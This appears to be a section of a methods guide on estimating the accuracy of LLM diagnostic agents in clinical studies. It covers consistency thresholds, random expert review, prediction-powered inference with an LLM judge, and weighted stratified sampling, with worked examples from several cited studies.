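| 0.90 or higher | 272 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Below 0.90 | 279 | 49 | 82.4% |
| All cases | 551 | 52 | 90.6% |

Only three of the cases above the threshold (49.4% of all cases) were wrong, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 97% to 99.6%.

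Consistency also fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues withheld the history from the simulated patient, who then had to make one up. The drop was appropriate because accuracy fell too, to 70.2%. The model's word probabilities fell much less, and for pneumonia they rose even though accuracy had dropped.

These results held up fairly well with other models. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, ran the same agent with three models on 546 MIMIC-IV admissions covering 12 diseases. The AUC was between 0.83 and 0.87. At the threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 55 to 63% of cases and was right on 96.0 to 98.4% of them.

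Zhang and colleagues also used 990 harder cases based on published case reports, where the signal was weaker and the AUC fell to 0.719. The best accuracy they reached was 89.9%, on the most consistent 32% of cases. The effect of a threshold also depends on technical choices, such as which program compares the diagnoses. At a threshold of 0.85, one program kept 74% of the MIMIC-IV cases and another kept 63%, and accuracy was no higher on the cases kept by the more lenient program.

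Physicians reviewed some of the consistent answers that had counted as errors. Some were real mistakes, such as a diagnosis of multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. In another case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis (inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel) and was apparently right, since the radiology report gave the same diagnosis. The recorded label was diverticulitis because the older ICD-9 system has no code for epiploic appendagitis.

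All of these accuracy figures come from comparing the diagnoses with recorded labels. Without labels, a researcher would know only that 272 cases were above the threshold and 279 below it. Nor can a researcher assume that the 98.9% figure holds for a new hospital, a new model or a different question, such as why a doctor prescribed a drug.

### A small random sample

Having experts label a modest number of randomly chosen cases removes much of the guesswork. Every case has the same chance of selection, so accuracy in the sample is an unbiased estimate of how often the predictions would match the experts' labels across the whole dataset.

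*AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (Ogorek, 2025) describes a study that did this for a task close to inferring why patients take a drug. GPT-4o assigned each drug a therapeutic class based on its name and daily dose. The researchers developed the prompt on aspirin, which prevents clots at low doses and relieves pain at higher ones. Their dataset contained 12,294 unique combinations of drug and dose. After a pilot test on 20 of these, they finalized the prompt and drew 200 others at random.

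Of 200 answers checked, 175 were graded as perfect, 10 as having a minor problem and 15 as having a major one. This suggests that 92.5% of answers in the whole dataset were at least mostly correct. The paper gives an 80% confidence interval of 90.1 to 94.9%. The more usual 95% interval would be about 89 to 96%.

The size of the dataset hardly affects this precision. A sample of 200 from a million combinations would give almost the same interval as 200 from 12,294.

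The 92.5% estimate applies only to the list the researchers sampled from, where each combination appeared once no matter how many patients took it. It is not the share of prescriptions that GPT-4o classified correctly, because that share depends much more on common drugs.

Random sampling also doesn't remove bias from the grading. The researchers graded the answers themselves after seeing them, and some grades were debatable. GPT-4o classified pregabalin, a relative of gabapentin, as an epilepsy drug all seven times it appeared, although it is best known as a treatment for nerve pain. The researchers counted these answers as mostly correct because doctors also prescribe pregabalin for epilepsy. Without these answers, the score would be 89%. Neither score shows why any particular patient took pregabalin.

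### Combining a judge with an expert sample

An LLM judge can check every case but makes errors, while experts can check only a few. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on all cases + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the random sample

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 predicted diagnoses. In a random sample of 200 of them, the judge passes 91% and experts pass 83%, so the judge's pass rate on the sample is 8 percentage points too high. The estimated accuracy for all 10,000 is therefore 90 − 8 = 82%.

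The 200 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 83%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.2 points either way. The combined estimate is more precise if the judge and the experts usually agree. Suppose they differ on 20 of the 200 cases, with the judge too lenient on 18 and too strict on 2. The calculation is:

- The average squared difference is 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10.
- Subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.08² = 0.0064, gives a variance of 0.0936.
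- Dividing by 200 gives 0.000468.
- The judge's pass rate on all 10,000 cases adds 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000009.
- The margin is 1.96 × √0.000477 = 0.043, or 4.3 points.

Without the judge, experts would have to review about 296 cases to reach the same margin, so the judge saves about 96 reviews. At the rates in Unell and colleagues' study, where an oncologist took 46.5 minutes per note at $500 an hour, that would be worth about $37,000.

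A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 40 of the 200 cases, with the same average difference of 8 points, the margin would be 6.1 points, wider than with the experts alone. In this example, the judge helps only if they disagree on fewer than about 30 cases. A later version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less useful.

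Unlike a latent class model, this method doesn't require the judge's errors to be unrelated to the diagnostic model's. If the judge accepts a mistake because it would make the same one, the experts will catch this in the sample, and the correction will account for it. The researcher also doesn't have to use error rates from another hospital, as researchers often do when they correct scores for an imperfect label.

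The sample must be random. If the experts picked 200 short, clear charts, they might find the judge only 2 points too lenient, and the corrected estimate would be 88%. The correction applies only to the model whose answers the experts checked, because a judge can be more lenient with one model than with another. To compare two models, the experts should review both models' answers for the same random patients.

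### Reviewing some groups more heavily

If a model is usually right, a random sample will contain few errors. Researchers can instead divide the cases into groups, or *strata*, and review a larger share of the cases in groups where they expect more errors. They then have to weight the results so that each reviewed case counts for the number of cases it represents.

Bao and colleagues did this with an agent that predicted, eight hours after patients arrived in the emergency department, whether they would die within 90 days. Three intensive care clinicians made their own predictions for 72 cases and then reviewed the agent's. The researchers deliberately included many of the agent's errors, so it was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases (46%), compared with 2,247 of all 8,570 (26%).

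Suppose the clinicians had found the record incomplete for 22 of the 33 wrong predictions and 13 of the 39 right ones.

| Agent's prediction | Cases in the cohort | Cases reviewed | Cohort cases per reviewed case | Incomplete records in the review (invented) | Estimated incomplete records in the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,247 | 33 | 68 | 22 | 1,498 |
| Right | 6,323 | 39 | 162 | 13 | 2,108 |
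| Total | 8,570 | 72 | | 35 (49%) | 3,606 (42%) |

Without weights, the researchers would report that 49% of records were incomplete. The weighted estimate is 42%.

The actual study used much finer groups, based on disease, database, outcome and whether the agent was right. Eight diseases and two options for each of the other three factors make 64 possible groups, for only 72 reviewed cases. Some reviewed cases therefore represented far more patients than others, and the results depended heavily on those few. Bao and colleagues report an effective sample size of 14.6, so the weighted sample was about as informative as 15 equally weighted cases. With just the two groups in the table, the effective sample size would have been about 62. Weighting could not represent the 77 patients in two groups with no reviewed cases.

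After weighting, the agent's AUROC for death within 90 days was 0.84, inside the clinicians' range of 0.82 to 0.89. Because the effective sample is so small, this is weak evidence that the agent and the clinicians were equally good. The 72 cases are more useful for examining how the agent fails, which doesn't require weights.

Researchers don't always weight their results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, physicians checked the judge's verdicts on 181 of the 551 cases. They reviewed all 29 pneumonia cases, so pneumonia made up 16% of the review but only 5% of the full set. The reported 92.3% agreement between the judge and the physicians is the unweighted proportion, 167 out of 181. Agreement across all 551 cases could be different, especially as pneumonia was the disease the agent diagnosed least accurately.

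Consistency is useful for grouping cases before sampling them for expert review. Suppose a new dataset resembled Zhang and colleagues' cases, with 1% errors among the consistent half and 18% among the rest, and experts could review 100 cases. A simple random sample would give a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. Reviewing 20 consistent and 80 inconsistent cases, and weighting the results, would reduce the margin to about 4.8 points. If consistency were unrelated to accuracy in the new dataset, the weighted estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin of error would be wider than a simple random sample's.

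### When the experts are wrong

Each of these sampling methods estimates how often the experts would accept the model's answers if they reviewed every case. This equals the model's accuracy only if the experts are right. Suppose the combined estimate is 82%, but in 10% of all cases the experts accepted a wrong diagnosis because the chart misled both them and the model. If they made no other mistakes, the model's true accuracy is 72%. Reviewing 2,000 cases instead of 200 would shrink the margin of error around 82% but would not move the estimate closer to 72%.

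In Unell and colleagues' study, two oncologists annotated the same notes for 11 patients and agreed on seven. Disagreements like these reveal some of the experts' mistakes, but not those that both experts made.

Bao and colleagues checked the predictions of an agent and three clinicians against hospital and death records, and found that the agent and clinicians often made the same mistakes. The agent wrongly predicted whether a patient would survive 90 days in 33 cases, and in 20 of them at least two of the clinicians were wrong too. Some of these outcomes may have been impossible to predict from the patient's record. But if the researchers had used the clinicians' majority opinion as the reference instead, they would have counted those 20 wrong predictions as correct.
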